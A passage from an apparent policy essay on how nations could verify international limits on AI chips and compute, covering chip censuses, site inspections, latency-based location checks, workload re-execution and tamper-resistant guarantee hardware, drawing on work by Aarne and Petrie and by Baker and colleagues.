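| Guarantee hardware on each chip | whether each chip obeyed the rules | no |

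A count would start with a census, which Aarne and Petrie think could cover nearly all the chips that matter, because a few multinational companies own most of them, house them in a limited number of large data centres and already have to keep export records. Inspectors would then visit sites at random and check chip factories for undeclared production. The system could probably leave out ordinary gaming chips, since a state that bought enough of them to matter would be easy to notice.

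This is convincing for the United States but less so for China, where smuggled chips equalled about half the openly acquired stock at the end of 2025 and their owners have no honest records to show. Beijing would have to admit to the smuggling before it could declare the chips, and Washington would have to promise not to punish the companies named. Aarne and Petrie accept that nobody could prove a government has no secret data centre, and expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for one.

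Chips could also help to verify their own location. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. This would make it harder to move declared chips to a secret site, but it wouldn't help to find undeclared chips.

### Checking what chips do

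Verifying limits on how chips are used takes much more than counting them, because an outsider cannot see what a data centre's chips are doing. Inspectors could ask a company to record its work. They could then pick a few short stretches at random and rerun them on a computer that both sides trust. If the results differ, the company has lied about what it ran.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) say this still needs work, because a state could write code and data designed to pass the check while doing something else. They propose six layers of verification that each provide separate evidence, so a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. They also warn that careless verification could expose companies' secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever holds the information. Chinese officials would hesitate to let American inspectors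 into a data centre that also serves the army, and American companies would fear the theft of their models.

Guarantee hardware is meant to solve that problem. In the design that Aarne and Petrie discuss, each AI chip sits in a tamper-resistant case with a small extra processor that monitors its activity. The processor could confirm that the chip had complied with an agreed rule without revealing anything else about the chip's work. It could also prevent the chip from breaking the rule. Prevention matters for smuggled chips because their owner can stop reporting, but the processor would still enforce the rule in a secret data centre.

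Each country would have to believe that the other had not built a secret way around the rules into the hardware. China has already questioned the security of the H20, a much simpler chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two guarantee processors, one designed and made by each side, and locking the chip whenever their outputs differ. They say this might, for example, raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

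Both sides would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, a 99 per cent chance of catching 5,000, and only about a 10 per cent chance of catching 100. That is good enough to protect a cap on compute, because breaking the cap takes many chips. It protects much less well against theft, since a single altered device might be enough to copy a model out of the system.

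The chips already in use have no such hardware. If every new chip had it starting tomorrow and the world's stock kept doubling each year, the old chips would still make up a quarter of the total after two years. A freeze on compute would slow their replacement, so governments would have to recall and refit chips that companies were using, or monitor them by other means.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that, with enough political will, countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon. But it also finds that the great majority of methods need years of research before countries could use them, and that spreading training across many sites would make cheating harder to detect. If AI reaches a decisive stage in 2027 or 2028, as supporters of strict chip controls fear, hardware that guarantees compliance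 will come too late. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on declarations, visits and spies. Because outsiders can estimate China's hidden stock of chips only to within a factor of five, those methods could support a ceiling near today's totals but not deep cuts.
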